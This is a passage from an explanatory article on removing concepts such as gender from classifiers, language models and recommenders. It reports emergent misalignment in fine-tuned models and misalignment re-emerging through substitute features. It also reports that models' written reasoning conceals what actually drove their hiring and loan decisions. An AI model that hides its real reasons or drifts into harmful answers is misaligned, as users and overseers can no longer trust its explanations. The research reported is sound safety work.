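Women and men now both average 0.5, as the condition requires. But the profession coordinate, which carried no information about gender among nurses before the edit, now separates male from female nurses perfectly. A rule that selects the values 0.7 and −0.3 would identify every woman in the data.

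Ravfogel and colleagues noticed that gender could still be recovered within a profession after an overall erasure, so in some experiments they trained each INLP classifier on people from a single, randomly chosen profession. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* also distinguishes erasure over a whole data set from erasure within each class. A request to "ignore gender" could mean either, so a developer has to decide which one the user wants.

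### A concept with no direction

Some concepts have no covariance to remove. One example is the product of two coordinates, a and b, in a representation where each is either +1 or −1 and all four combinations are equally common.

| a | b | Concept (a · b) |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 |

Whether the concept is +1 or −1, a is positive half the time and negative half the time, so its average is zero in both cases. The same is true of b. Neither coordinate correlates with the concept, no linear predictor can beat guessing, and LEACE leaves the representation exactly as it was. Yet the two coordinates together reveal the concept every time:

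concept = |a + b| − 1

A network needs only two ordinary units to calculate whether two features, a and b, match. In a set of résumés, a could record whether the writing is formal and b whether the job is technical. If men wrote formally for technical jobs and informally for others, and women did the opposite, the network could infer gender from the two features together but not from either one alone.

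*MANCE* (2026) addresses part of this problem. After applying LEACE, it removes the two directions in which the two groups differ most in variance, and a further procedure handles any remaining signal. In the example, the points lie along one diagonal when the concept is +1 and along the other when it is −1. Removing both diagonals erases the concept but also erases a and b completely. If the concept were the product of three such coordinates, the two groups would have the same averages, variances and covariances, so this step would have no directions to remove.

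Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical method can hide a concept from every possible predictor without damaging the rest of the representation, unless the developer knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, they say, the representation could hold the concept in encrypted form.

The linear guarantee is therefore most useful just before a network's final layer, which in many classifiers only adds up weighted activations. If a developer erases a concept earlier, later layers may recover it by combining the information that remains. Belrose and colleagues suggest erasing the concept at every layer in turn, but say it is unclear whether a network trained this way would learn to encode it nonlinearly.

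### Sparse autoencoders and SHIFT

LEACE and INLP can remove only a concept that someone has thought of and labelled. Sparse autoencoders start with the network instead. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller program that learns to rewrite a layer's activations x as a sum:

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + error

Each v is a feature's fixed direction, each f is how active that feature is, and b is a constant. Training rewards keeping most f values at zero, so only a few features are active at once. A person can then name a feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly. Single units of a network are much harder to name because each tends to respond to many unrelated things.

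Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used such features to remove gender from a profession classifier. They gave themselves the worst possible training data: biographies of male professors and female nurses only, so that gender predicted the label perfectly. Their method, SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Find the features that contribute most to the classifier's answers.
2. Have a person inspect each one and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
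3. Set the irrelevant ones to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same data.

The researchers found 67 features in a classifier built on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and switched off 55 of them. Many of these promoted words associated with women in women's biographies. They tested the edited classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

| Method | Matches the profession | Matches the gender | Profession accuracy for the worst group |
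|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Classifier limited to named concepts | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Switching off 55 single units | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

If a classifier ignored gender, its predictions would match gender 50% of the time. SHIFT came close to this rate, even though the people choosing the features had no examples in which gender and profession didn't match. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) scores an edit by how much of the gap it closes between the original classifier and one trained on balanced data. By this measure, SHIFT without retraining scores 0.86.

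Retraining helped here, although it had brought back much of the bias after LEACE. The remaining features probably predicted profession well enough that any leftover information about gender added little during training. This might not be true of hiring, where past decisions depended on gender and the other features can't fully explain them.

The researchers judged the features themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how well a hiring manager would judge them. Their autoencoders also missed 1% to 15% of the variation in the activations, and nobody can inspect or switch off that part.

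Disabling features can go wrong when they mix concepts, as happened with an earlier system. *FIND* (2020) displayed the features a text classifier had learned as word clouds and let people disable them. Some features mixed gender with occupation, as in "his surgical expertise". In classifiers for abusive language, the researchers disabled an average of 12 of 30 features based on online workers' answers, and gender bias increased. An annotator then disabled every feature that involved a gendered word, about 18 of 30, including some that also detected abuse. This reduced the bias on all but one measure.

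### Blocking a concept during training

Switching off a feature in a finished network can hurt its performance, because the network learned its task with that feature available. Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, blocks the unwanted direction while the network is still learning. At each training step the program replaces the activations h with

h − (h · v)v

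where v is the unwanted direction, scaled to length 1. The network has to produce the training answers without it. A change that would help only by way of v doesn't reduce the error, so training has no reason to make it. Developers lift the block when training ends.

One test of the method uses a strange side effect of fine-tuning. When developers train a language model to write insecure code, it can start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions about ethics or personal advice, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The goal is for the model to learn the narrow task, insecure code, without the wider change. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, compare results for a coding model with 32 billion parameters:

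| Training method | Misaligned answers to general questions | Insecure code on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| Concept ablation, using the main directions of variation | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| Concept ablation, using autoencoder features | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| GRASP | 0.0% | 92.3% |

Before fine-tuning, the model wrote insecure code 39.9% of the time. Concept ablation therefore kept most of what the model was supposed to learn and removed 40% to 88% of the misalignment.

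Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, who propose GRASP, argue that deleting a direction goes too far because the model may also need it for legitimate purposes. GRASP first fine-tunes the model in the ordinary way and finds the strongest single pattern in how each layer's parameters changed. It then discards that model, starts again, and subtracts the pattern from every update. The model keeps any use it already made of the direction but can't learn to rely on it more. Nobody has to label or identify the unwanted concept. The method assumes that the unwanted trait changes the parameters more strongly and uniformly than the task does. If the task had the strongest effect, GRASP would keep the model from learning the task.

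GRASP was less effective on naturally occurring text. Fine-tuning a small model on financial advice from Reddit, 70% of it from right-leaning posts, raised the probability of a right-leaning answer to unrelated political questions from 33.6% to 47.3%. GRASP held the probability to 39.7%, which left almost half of the increase. Ablating activations during training, using directions found by GRASP's approach, reduced the probability only to 45.9%.

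Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, use a penalty instead of a block. They found 20 autoencoder features that could cause misalignment in a normal model when strengthened and reduce it in a misaligned model when weakened. For a feature that promotes misalignment, the penalty during fine-tuning is

max(0, activation now − activation in the original model)²

so it applies only when training makes the feature more active than before. (For features that suppress misalignment, the sign is reversed.) Averaged over six kinds of bad advice or insecure code, one setting cut misalignment by 93% and performance on the narrow task by about 4%.

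That was after one pass through the training data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu continued training, misalignment gradually returned, even with strong penalties. It also returned when they froze all the layers after the one they were monitoring, so the workaround didn't depend on changes to those later layers. They found new features in the monitored layer that could produce the same behaviour, and penalising these too kept misalignment lower. The network had replaced the blocked features with others that did a similar job, just as a linear model replaces gender with men's phrases. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues saw something similar with a version of their method that used a labelled direction. Misalignment rose from 0.6% to 3.3% when they trained that version for a second pass, but stayed at zero through three passes with GRASP.

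The choice of features matters as much as the method of blocking them. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) blocked autoencoder features while fine-tuning a model on medical text. Blocking features related to artefacts in the records improved the model's predictions, but blocking the same number of features related to mortality made them worse.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

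Sparse autoencoders take a lot of computing power to train, and it isn't clear that they are always worth it. *AxBench* (2025) found that even simple baselines beat them at steering, which means adjusting a model's activations to push its answers towards a concept. In response, *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that autoencoders can outperform those baselines. Both papers are about adding a concept, which is a different problem from removing one.

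The evidence on exclusion is mixed. In the insecure code test, concept ablation left less misalignment when it used the main directions of variation than when it used autoencoder features, with a small loss in task performance. Ustaomeroglu and Qu, however, balanced safety and task performance better by penalising autoencoder features than by steering, changing the training prompts or keeping the whole model close to the original.

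The clearest advantage of autoencoder features is that people can find an unwanted concept without labelled examples of it. If the hiring manager already has a balanced set of correctly labelled examples, she may not need these features. In Marks and colleagues' experiment, a classifier trained in the ordinary way on balanced data predicted the profession correctly 93.0% of the time, about the same as SHIFT with retraining, and was slightly more accurate for the worst-performing group.

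## Telling a language model in words what to ignore

The edits to networks described so far require access to the training data, the parameters or the activations. Someone who uses a commercial language model through an app has no such access, but she can type "ignore the applicant's gender". Writing this instruction takes almost no effort and no technical skill. It takes effect with the next answer and lasts until she deletes it.

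### An instruction is part of the input

A language model calculates the next text from the text it has received. An instruction adds to that text and leaves the model's weights unchanged. If the hiring manager puts her instruction above a résumé, the network still processes the applicant's name and pronouns. Whether they affect the answer depends on how training shaped the model's response to such instructions.

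A simplified example shows what the instruction has to do. Suppose a model scores applicants with

score = qualifications + 2 · gender + c · instruction

where gender is 1 for men and 0 for women, and instruction is 1 if the prompt contains the manager's sentence. Her sentence then changes every score by c, and the gap between men and women stays at 2. To close the gap, the instruction has to weaken the effect of gender itself:

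score = qualifications + 2 · (1 − s) · gender

Here s measures how strongly the instruction suppresses gender, from 0 to 1. If s is 0.9, the gap shrinks to 0.2. Neural networks can learn interactions like this, but nobody can look up s or set it to 1. Its value may also vary with the rest of the prompt.

### Labels, rules and prompts

Written instructions work well for telling a model what to look for. In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (Wang, Yurechko and colleagues, 2024), 37 people with no programming experience built filters for unwanted YouTube comments. They first marked 100 comments on videos about gun control as "keep" or "remove", so the researchers could test each filter against its maker's judgement. Participants then had 15 minutes with each of three systems, in random order. One used active learning to choose comments for them to label, then trained a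 naive Bayes classifier on those labels. Another applied keyword rules, which could include combinations and exceptions. The third gave GPT-4 their written descriptions of unwanted comments.

| | Labels | Rules | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score, compared with labels | – | +0.04 (not significant) | +0.14 |
| Share of unwanted comments caught, compared with labels | – | −0.03 (not significant) | +0.21 |
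| Share of removals that were correct, compared with labels | – | +0.10 | +0.07 (not significant) |
| Comments reviewed, on average | 133 | 127 | 53 |
| Easiest for | Preferences people felt but couldn't define | Specific topics or events | Clear, general preferences |

Prompts were also fastest, reaching 95% of their best F1 score within five minutes on average. After that they improved little, while labels and rules kept improving from a lower start. One participant pasted an unwanted comment into the prompt as an example, and the model still didn't remove it. Another couldn't work out why a filter had removed "Jessica is the best". To refine their prompts, people often used techniques from the other two methods, listing forbidden words or adding misclassified comments as examples.

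Participants showed no clear overall preference among the three systems. Labelling was the least frustrating, and some people liked rules because they could see exactly why a comment had disappeared. One said they would use rules to avoid news of a distressing event, such as a bombing. The study used a 2023 version of GPT-4. A current model would probably handle subtle descriptions better, but users would still find it hard to put a vague preference into words.

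### Hiring decisions with realistic details

An exclusion requires the model to read something without letting it affect the answer, whereas a filter has to find something in the text. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested this with real résumés from IT workers. They changed the names and pronouns to suggest a Black or white man or woman, left everything else the same, and asked language models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a reminder that discrimination is illegal to a long statement of fair hiring principles.

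With short, simple prompts, the models treated the groups almost equally, as earlier studies had found. The researchers then added details a real employer might include: the company's name, the office locations and a description of its culture from Meta's public careers page. The table averages their results over the four instructions. A positive number means the model selected Black candidates for interviews more often than white candidates with the same résumés.

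| Model | Simple prompt, gap in points | With Meta's details | With Meta's details and an internal edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.1 | 8.9 | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 8.4 | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 6.6 | not tested |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.6 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.2 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | −0.5 |

The models also tended to favour women over men, usually by a smaller margin. Claude 4 Sonnet still chose Black candidates 7.1 points more often when given an instruction explicitly not to favour historically disadvantaged groups. The gaps were similar after the researchers deleted the passages about diversity from Meta's text. Asking the models to give brief reasons before answering largely removed the racial gap, but it returned when the researchers also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

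Every prompt contained an anti-bias instruction, so the experiment shows how much bias remained but not how much the instructions removed. It seems that either s in the earlier formula was close to 1 in the simple prompts or the models had little bias to suppress, and the results can't show which.

The internal edit worked much better. Karvonen and Marks used separate, artificial examples to find the directions along which the model's activations differed by race and gender. As the model processed a résumé, they moved its activations to the midpoint between the groups along those directions. The edit requires access to the activations, so they could apply it only to the four open models. The average gaps almost disappeared, but some remained under individual instructions. Under one instruction, Gemma-3 12B still favoured women by 5.4 points.

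The edit also lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 points. Gemma-3 12B selected 67% of candidates for interviews, up from 54%, and the rate rose for both Black and white candidates. An employer would have to check for such changes as well as for bias.

In another test, the résumés had no names but mentioned a college alumni group. In both Mistral and Gemma-3 12B, candidates linked to Howard or Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, did an average of 7.6 points better than those linked to Georgetown or Emory. The internal edit reduced these gaps to about two points or less, which suggests that the models were inferring race from the college. Colleges also differ in prestige and other ways, so race may not explain the whole gap.

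### "Ignore it" and "if you didn't know"

An instruction to ignore race could mean that the model should treat racial groups equally, or that it should answer as it would have without knowing the person's race. Christian and Mazor measured both in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026). They wrote 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan, and varied the person's race and gender. They also wrote a version of each that mentioned neither and used "they". Their score was the logarithm of the odds of "yes", so an increase of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

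| Prompt | Qwen2.5-7B: average distance from the answer without race or gender | GPT-4.1: same measure |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Don't discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Answer from a redacted copy placed below the original | 3.81 | 7.25 |

The first three instructions partly reduced the differences between groups, but both models still favoured Black people. The redacted copy removed the significant differences. Yet all four approaches moved the answers further from those the models gave when race and gender were left out. Part of the reason is that instructions can shift everyone's score, as c does in the first formula. Both models became more likely to answer "yes" when told to ignore race and gender.

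Christian and Mazor's solution was to let the model consult a fresh copy of itself that received only the redacted request. When they supplied the copy's answer, both models mostly followed it, and the significant differences between groups disappeared. The models were less reliable when they had to redact the request and consult the copy themselves. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 consulted a copy in only 24% of cases, and a third of its requests to the copy still contained gendered pronouns.

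A blinded copy never receives the name but can still use proxies, which is the weakness of fairness through unawareness. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a study in which résumé text still revealed applicants' demographic identity to nine open models after the identifying details were removed.

The same problem affects passages that have nothing to do with race or gender. Companies often use language models to grade other models' work, and the prompt may include an earlier grade. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to grade 20 texts from 0 to 5, sometimes showing them a random earlier grade below 4. Seven of the eight gave lower grades when they saw the earlier one. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's grades fell by 0.71 on average, and the share of texts it accepted fell by 22 percentage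 points. For one combination of model and task, the researchers added a warning to disregard the earlier grade, but it didn't reduce the effect. In a separate test on a company's data, the warning did improve accuracy.

Language models can ignore some kinds of information. *Judge AI* (2026) found that language models deciding legal cases disregarded sympathy for a party when the law made it irrelevant, while human judges did not. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites a study in which models grading answers often ignored a wrong reference answer. The paper concludes that a misleading signal's influence depends on the task and the signal's form. A user therefore can't assume that an instruction to ignore one kind of information will work for another.

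### What the stated reasoning leaves out

The reasoning a model writes before it answers may not show whether it followed an instruction to ignore something. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, and the written reasoning never mentioned either as a factor. For one résumé from a military technician, the model recommended an interview when the candidate was named Tamika Williams, citing "transferable" skills, but rejected the candidate when he was named Todd Baker, citing a lack of experience at modern technology companies.

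Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for such hidden influences. Their program

1. asks a language model which properties of an application might affect a decision;
2. writes versions of each application that differ in one property;
3. checks whether the decisions differ more than chance would explain;
4. discards any property that the model cites as a reason in more than 30% of the cases where its decision changed.

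Across seven models and three tasks (hiring, loans and university admissions), the program found biases involving gender, ethnicity, religion, writing style and fluency in Spanish. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often for applicants from minority religions, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where its decision changed. To test the program, the researchers told a model to secretly favour certain properties, and the program detected 85% of these biases.

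Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographic details much more often than the other models. In loan decisions it sometimes mentioned a detail and called it irrelevant. Neither calling a detail irrelevant nor leaving it out proves that it had no effect on the decision. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 kinds of bias in five models' reasoning and answers, and found correlations between the two mostly below 0.6.

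An instruction may also affect the answer more than the reasoning behind it. In *ReasonIF* (2025), six reasoning models followed 57.3% of instructions in their answers but 15.6% in their reasoning. Those instructions included formatting rules, such as writing only in capitals, so they don't directly test whether a model ignores a fact.

Asking the model afterwards what it relied on isn't much better. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven leading models questions along with a user's suggested answer, and asked them to name any information their answer relied on. The researchers then repeated each question four times without the suggestion. They counted a suggestion as influential if the model had given the suggested answer at first but gave it at most once in the four repeats. Nine of the models acknowledged influential suggestions in only 1% to 31% of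 cases.

Zhou and colleagues used the repeated answers to correct each model's statements about what it had relied on, then fine-tuned the model on the corrected statements. On a measure where guessing scores 0.50, four open models scored between 0.49 and 0.80 before this training and between 0.85 and 0.90 after it. None of the eleven leading models, which did not have this training, scored above 0.66. Training one model instead to admit the influence in its reasoning had no effect on what it told the user in its final answer.

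### What newer models do better

The models that Karvonen and Marks tested are now at least a year and a half old, and there have been some signs of progress since. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, from 2025, named the user's suggestion in 71% of the cases where it mattered, but also in 65% of those where it didn't. For the newer GPT-5.5, the figures were 55% and 23%, so its statements were a better guide to whether the suggestion had mattered.

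The evidence of steady progress is less clear in hiring. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models and found that GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured white applicants by 2.1 percentage points and men by 1.9. Models from 2024 onwards favoured women or showed no gender gap, and the racial bias had reversed. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* describes a preregistered study by Vohra and Ravikiran that found no reliable difference in any of 36 comparisons across hiring, lending and medical triage. But the study's applications differed only by name, and Karvonen and Marks had also found little bias until they added details about the employer.

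The direction of the bias can even depend on what the user asks. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five mostly older models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés. The estimates for men were 1.0% to 2.8% higher than those for women with the same work history, education and skills. Part of this gap came from descriptions the researchers had added, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Still, a manager who told a model to correct for a bias against women might improve its salary estimates but make its interview decisions less fair.

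Different wording can also bring back a bias that didn't appear in one test. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) found prompts that made a model approve fewer mortgages for applicants with names associated with Black people, although the prompts didn't mention race. The hiring manager should therefore repeat her tests whenever she changes the prompt or the provider updates the model. If gender must not affect a decision, it is safer to remove names, pronouns and other obvious clues from the résumé before the model receives it, and then test whether the remaining clues affect the result. An instruction alone is better suited to preferences, such as which comments to hide, where an occasional failure does little harm.

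### Turning criticism into a lasting change

An instruction works only while it is in the prompt. Developers can make its effect last by using written criticism to retrain the model. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) describes a method called self-distillation:

1. The model answers a question.
2. It receives a written criticism of the answer.
3. The same model answers again, with the criticism in its prompt.
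4. Training adjusts the weights so that the model gives answers like the second one when it receives only the original question.

According to *A Brief Overview* (2026), the criticism can come from a person or from a failed software test. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes other versions, which differ in how much of the criticism they keep. Some early systems trained only on the improved answer. Later ones also trained on the criticism, so that the model could learn how criticism leads to a correction. Others reduce the criticism to a single score, which loses the explanation of what was wrong.

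Specific criticism seems to work best. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, trained a model on another model's comments on each step of its reasoning. It scored 5.3 points higher than a model trained by the same method with a reference solution in place of the comments. The comments mainly changed the steps that had gone wrong. The reference solution pushed the model to change every step, including correct ones, because its wording differed from the model's.

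These methods may not fully exclude a feature, because the model learns to imitate the answers it gives with the criticism in its prompt, and those answers may still depend on what the user asked it to ignore. If the hiring manager's instruction leaves a nine-point gap between two groups, successful training would build roughly that gap into the weights. A developer could instead train the model to imitate a copy that isn't given the applicant's gender, but that copy's answers could still reflect any proxies left in the résumé.

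## Exclusion controls in recommender systems

Someone who is tired of betting videos on YouTube or TikTok only has to press "Not interested", whereas a language model's user has to write an instruction to exclude something from an answer. Shopping sites such as Taobao have similar buttons. Users can't see what pressing these buttons changes.

### What a recommender learns from

A recommender system predicts how a person will respond to each available item and shows the items with the best predicted responses. It learns from explicit signals, such as likes, ratings and presses of "Not interested", and from implicit ones, such as clicks and viewing time. Implicit signals are far more plentiful. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (De Toni, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) examined a month of data from Kuaishou, a Chinese video app, for 7,601 users who had flagged at least one video as unwanted. These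 users watched an average of 7,417 videos each, and 60% of them flagged fewer than one in 1,000.

A recommender can count a view in a video's favour even if the viewer disliked it. *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok* (2022) points out that users can undo a like or unfollow someone, but they can't "unwatch" a video. Treating every skip as a dislike also works badly, according to *Understanding and Modeling Passive-Negative Feedback for Short-video Sequential Recommendation* (2023), because people skip videos in similar categories to the ones they enjoy.

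### What each control might change

Platforms keep most of their code and data private, so outsiders have to infer what a control does from tests, its name and the company's statements.

| Control | Closest kind of edit | What users can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| "Dislike" or "Not interested" | Negative label | How far it affects similar videos |
| "Don't recommend channel" | Filter on the output | Whether it also counts against similar channels |
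| Remove from watch history | Data deletion | Whether the model loses what it learned from the video |
| Keyword filter | Filter on the output | Which parts of a video the filter checks |
| Topic slider | Change of weight | Whether it changes the model or only re-ranks its results |

An example with invented numbers shows why the difference matters. Alice watches hockey clips on a video app and wants it to stop showing her betting clips. The app shows a betting clip if it estimates at least a 20% chance that she will watch to the end. Other hockey fans finish 30% of the betting clips they see, so the app starts its estimate for Alice as if she had seen ten and finished three. It then adds the ten she has really seen, of which she finished eight, and gets (3 + 8)/(10 + 10), or 55%.

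| What Alice does | Kind of edit | Estimate | Betting clips in her feed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 11/20 = 55% | Yes |
| Presses "Not interested" on six more clips | Label | 11/26 = 42% | Yes |
| Deletes the original ten from her history | Data deletion | 3/10 = 30% | Yes |
| Deletes the ten, then presses "Not interested" on six more | Both | 3/16 = 19% | No |
| Does both, then finishes one more betting clip | Both, plus a new view | 4/17 = 24% | Yes |
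| Moves a betting slider to half | Change of weight | 55% ÷ 2 = 28% | Yes |
| Blocks betting clips | Filter | 55% | No, if the app recognises them |

The deletion in this example is perfect machine unlearning, but the app still recommends betting clips because Alice likes hockey, which is a proxy for betting.

### Mozilla's test of YouTube

The largest experiment on these buttons, *Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, Mozilla, 2022), tested YouTube's controls with 22,722 volunteers. The volunteers installed RegretsReporter, a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube's recommendations.

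In Mozilla's *Quantitative study*, the extension randomly assigned each volunteer to one of six groups. In four groups, pressing the button sent YouTube a different signal: "Dislike", "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel" or a request to remove the video from the watch history. In the comparison group the button did nothing, and the sixth group didn't get the button. From December 2021 to June 2022, 6,147 people rejected 30,314 videos, and the extension recorded about 568 million recommendations.

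The researchers counted a recommendation as bad if it resembled a video the person had already rejected. Twenty-four research assistants judged 44,434 pairs of videos, and a machine learning model estimated similarity for the rest of the 163 million pairs. Mozilla acknowledged that one press of a button may not justify suppressing a whole topic, and that what people watch later could give YouTube a reason to recommend similar videos.

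Compared with the button that did nothing, "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of bad recommendations and removal from the watch history prevented 29%. "Dislike" prevented 12% and "Not interested" 11%. These figures come from high-risk pairs that the assistants judged. Mozilla's *Does this button work?* describes a user who removed a video called "A Grandma Ate Cookie Dough For Lunch Every Week" from their history. Over the next three months, YouTube recommended dozens of videos with similar titles, and one with the same title.

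YouTube objected that Mozilla had misunderstood the controls. According to The Hill's *Dislike button has little impact on YouTube recommendations*, YouTube spokeswoman Elena Hernandez said users could block a video or channel, but the controls did not filter out whole topics or viewpoints because this could create echo chambers. By that account, many of the recommendations Mozilla counted as bad were not failures of the controls. But users can't tell from the words "Not interested" whether the button applies to the video, the channel or the subject.

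One press is also a poor guide to what someone wants to avoid, which is a practical reason not to turn each press into a ban on a topic. In data reported in *CoNRec* (2026), the next item a person disliked covered only 17% of their four main negative interests, while a week of dislikes covered 48%.

Tubefilter (2022) noted that the volunteers may not represent YouTube users and that Mozilla's Firefox competes with Google's Chrome. Random assignment still makes the comparison between buttons fair, at least for people who install such an extension.

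### Simulated users got a different result

Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, used automated accounts instead of volunteers. In August 2022, each account watched 40 videos on one of four political or religious topics. To remove the topic, it then repeated one action 40 times, such as pressing "Not interested" whenever a video from a list of channels on that topic appeared on the homepage. The researchers compared the top ten recommendations before and after these actions.

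| Control | Mozilla: bad recommendations prevented | Liu and colleagues: average reduction on the homepage |
|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 49% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% |
| Dislike | 12% | 45% for watched videos, 30% for recommended ones |
| Not interested | 11% | 88% |

"Not interested" was the least effective control in Mozilla's experiment but the most effective in Liu and colleagues' experiment. The most likely explanation is that the automated accounts used it more persistently. They pressed the button at every opportunity and stopped watching the topic, whereas the Mozilla volunteers who rejected any videos rejected about five each and could keep watching similar ones. Mozilla also counted the recommendations beside a video along with those on the homepage, and Liu and colleagues found that no method significantly affected the recommendations beside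 a video.

The individual results are less certain than the averages because each combination of topic and method had only five accounts and about 50 homepage recommendations. Deleting 40 entries from the history should have cleared nearly everything an account had watched. The share of unwanted videos fell to between 0% and 4% for three topics, but only from 32% to 24% for videos attacking religion. Accounts assigned to that topic had averaged 11% before watching any videos. The difference could be chance, or YouTube could have kept something it learned from the deleted views.

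Many people can't benefit from these controls because they don't know about them. In a survey of American adults, 44% had not known that "Not interested" existed. Only 35% had known about "Don't recommend channel", although people who had used it rated it the most effective control.

### When an old interest returns on TikTok

*When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) audited TikTok's main feed to test whether an exclusion lasts, using automated accounts that simulated an interest in cooking, fitness or sports betting. After 25 videos from a search and 200 from the feed, betting made up 44.5% of one account's feed, compared with 1.5% for an account that skipped everything.

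The researchers then copied the account's viewing history to several new accounts by replaying the data that the app had sent to TikTok. They skipped every video on some of these accounts. On others, they watched each video on the topic in full and then marked it "Not Interested", so that feedback had to outweigh a full view.

In a first test, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the next 200 videos for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped them, and 4.75% for accounts that pressed "Not Interested". The last figure was not significantly different from that for accounts with no history. The researchers then ran the experiment five times for each of the three topics. "Not Interested" reduced the unwanted videos significantly more than skipping did in ten of the 15 runs, and about as much in the other five.

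For the next 200 videos, some accounts started watching the topic again while their twins continued to reject it. The researchers called it a relapse if an account that had resumed watching then got significantly more videos on the topic.

| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

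TikTok's button therefore seems to work more like a label than a filter, because later viewing can outweigh it. That is sensible for someone who has started to enjoy cooking videos again, but much less helpful for someone trying to stop gambling, who may press the button because she expects to watch the next betting video if it appears.

The accounts behaved more consistently than people do, and they didn't develop a new interest to replace the old one. Kaplan and colleagues warn that real users may get different results. Their findings may also become outdated quickly. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that earlier audits were hard to reproduce and that their results held only for a short time.

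### Filtering the output

A filter can enforce an exclusion whatever the model learns. The app calculates its scores as usual and then removes blocked items from the list. If Alice finishes a betting clip, the next one gets a higher score, but the filter still removes it. Retraining doesn't change the filter either, so a proxy for betting, such as hockey, can't bring the clip back.

The filter removes only the items it can identify. After Liu and colleagues used "Don't recommend channel" on their accounts, at most 2% of homepage recommendations came from blocked channels, but 16% to 24% came from other channels on the same topic. A filter also doesn't change the model's estimate of Alice's interest in betting, so any page or advertisement that uses the estimate without the filter can still reflect it.

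Even blocking a single video may not stop a recommender from showing it again. About 8% of the Kuaishou users in De Toni and colleagues' data saw a video again after flagging it, although *CoNRec* reports that current systems typically remove disliked items permanently.

De Toni and colleagues designed a filter that limits the average share of unwanted videos without requiring the app to recognise topics. It removes every video whose score falls below a threshold λ. To set the threshold, the program takes past data from n users and finds the lowest λ for which

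(n / (n + 1)) · R(λ) + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ α

Here R(λ) is the average share of recommended videos that these users flagged, and α is the highest share the user will accept. The extra 1/(n + 1) allows for the possibility that the next user flags everything. If α is 5%, the share in the past data must be at most 4.0% with 99 users, or 4.9% with 999. The guarantee applies to the average over users, if new users resemble the earlier ones.

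Raising the minimum score a video needs to be recommended works with any trained recommender and requires no retraining, but it can make the list very short. Suppose an unwanted video has a score of 5 and three acceptable ones have a score of 1. A threshold high enough to remove the unwanted video also removes the other three. The app can avoid this by using a separate score for how likely the user is to flag a video, or it can fill the gaps with videos the user has already watched without complaint.

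De Toni and colleagues tested the second option on Kuaishou data. Refilling the list kept the share of unwanted videos within the limit if the program reused only videos the person had spent some time watching. Without this condition, the share exceeded the limit, because people sometimes flag a video only on the second viewing. The method also discarded new videos that users would have liked, and removing all unwanted videos required replacing the whole list. Because one threshold applied to everyone, people who flagged many videos made the filter stricter for those who flagged few.

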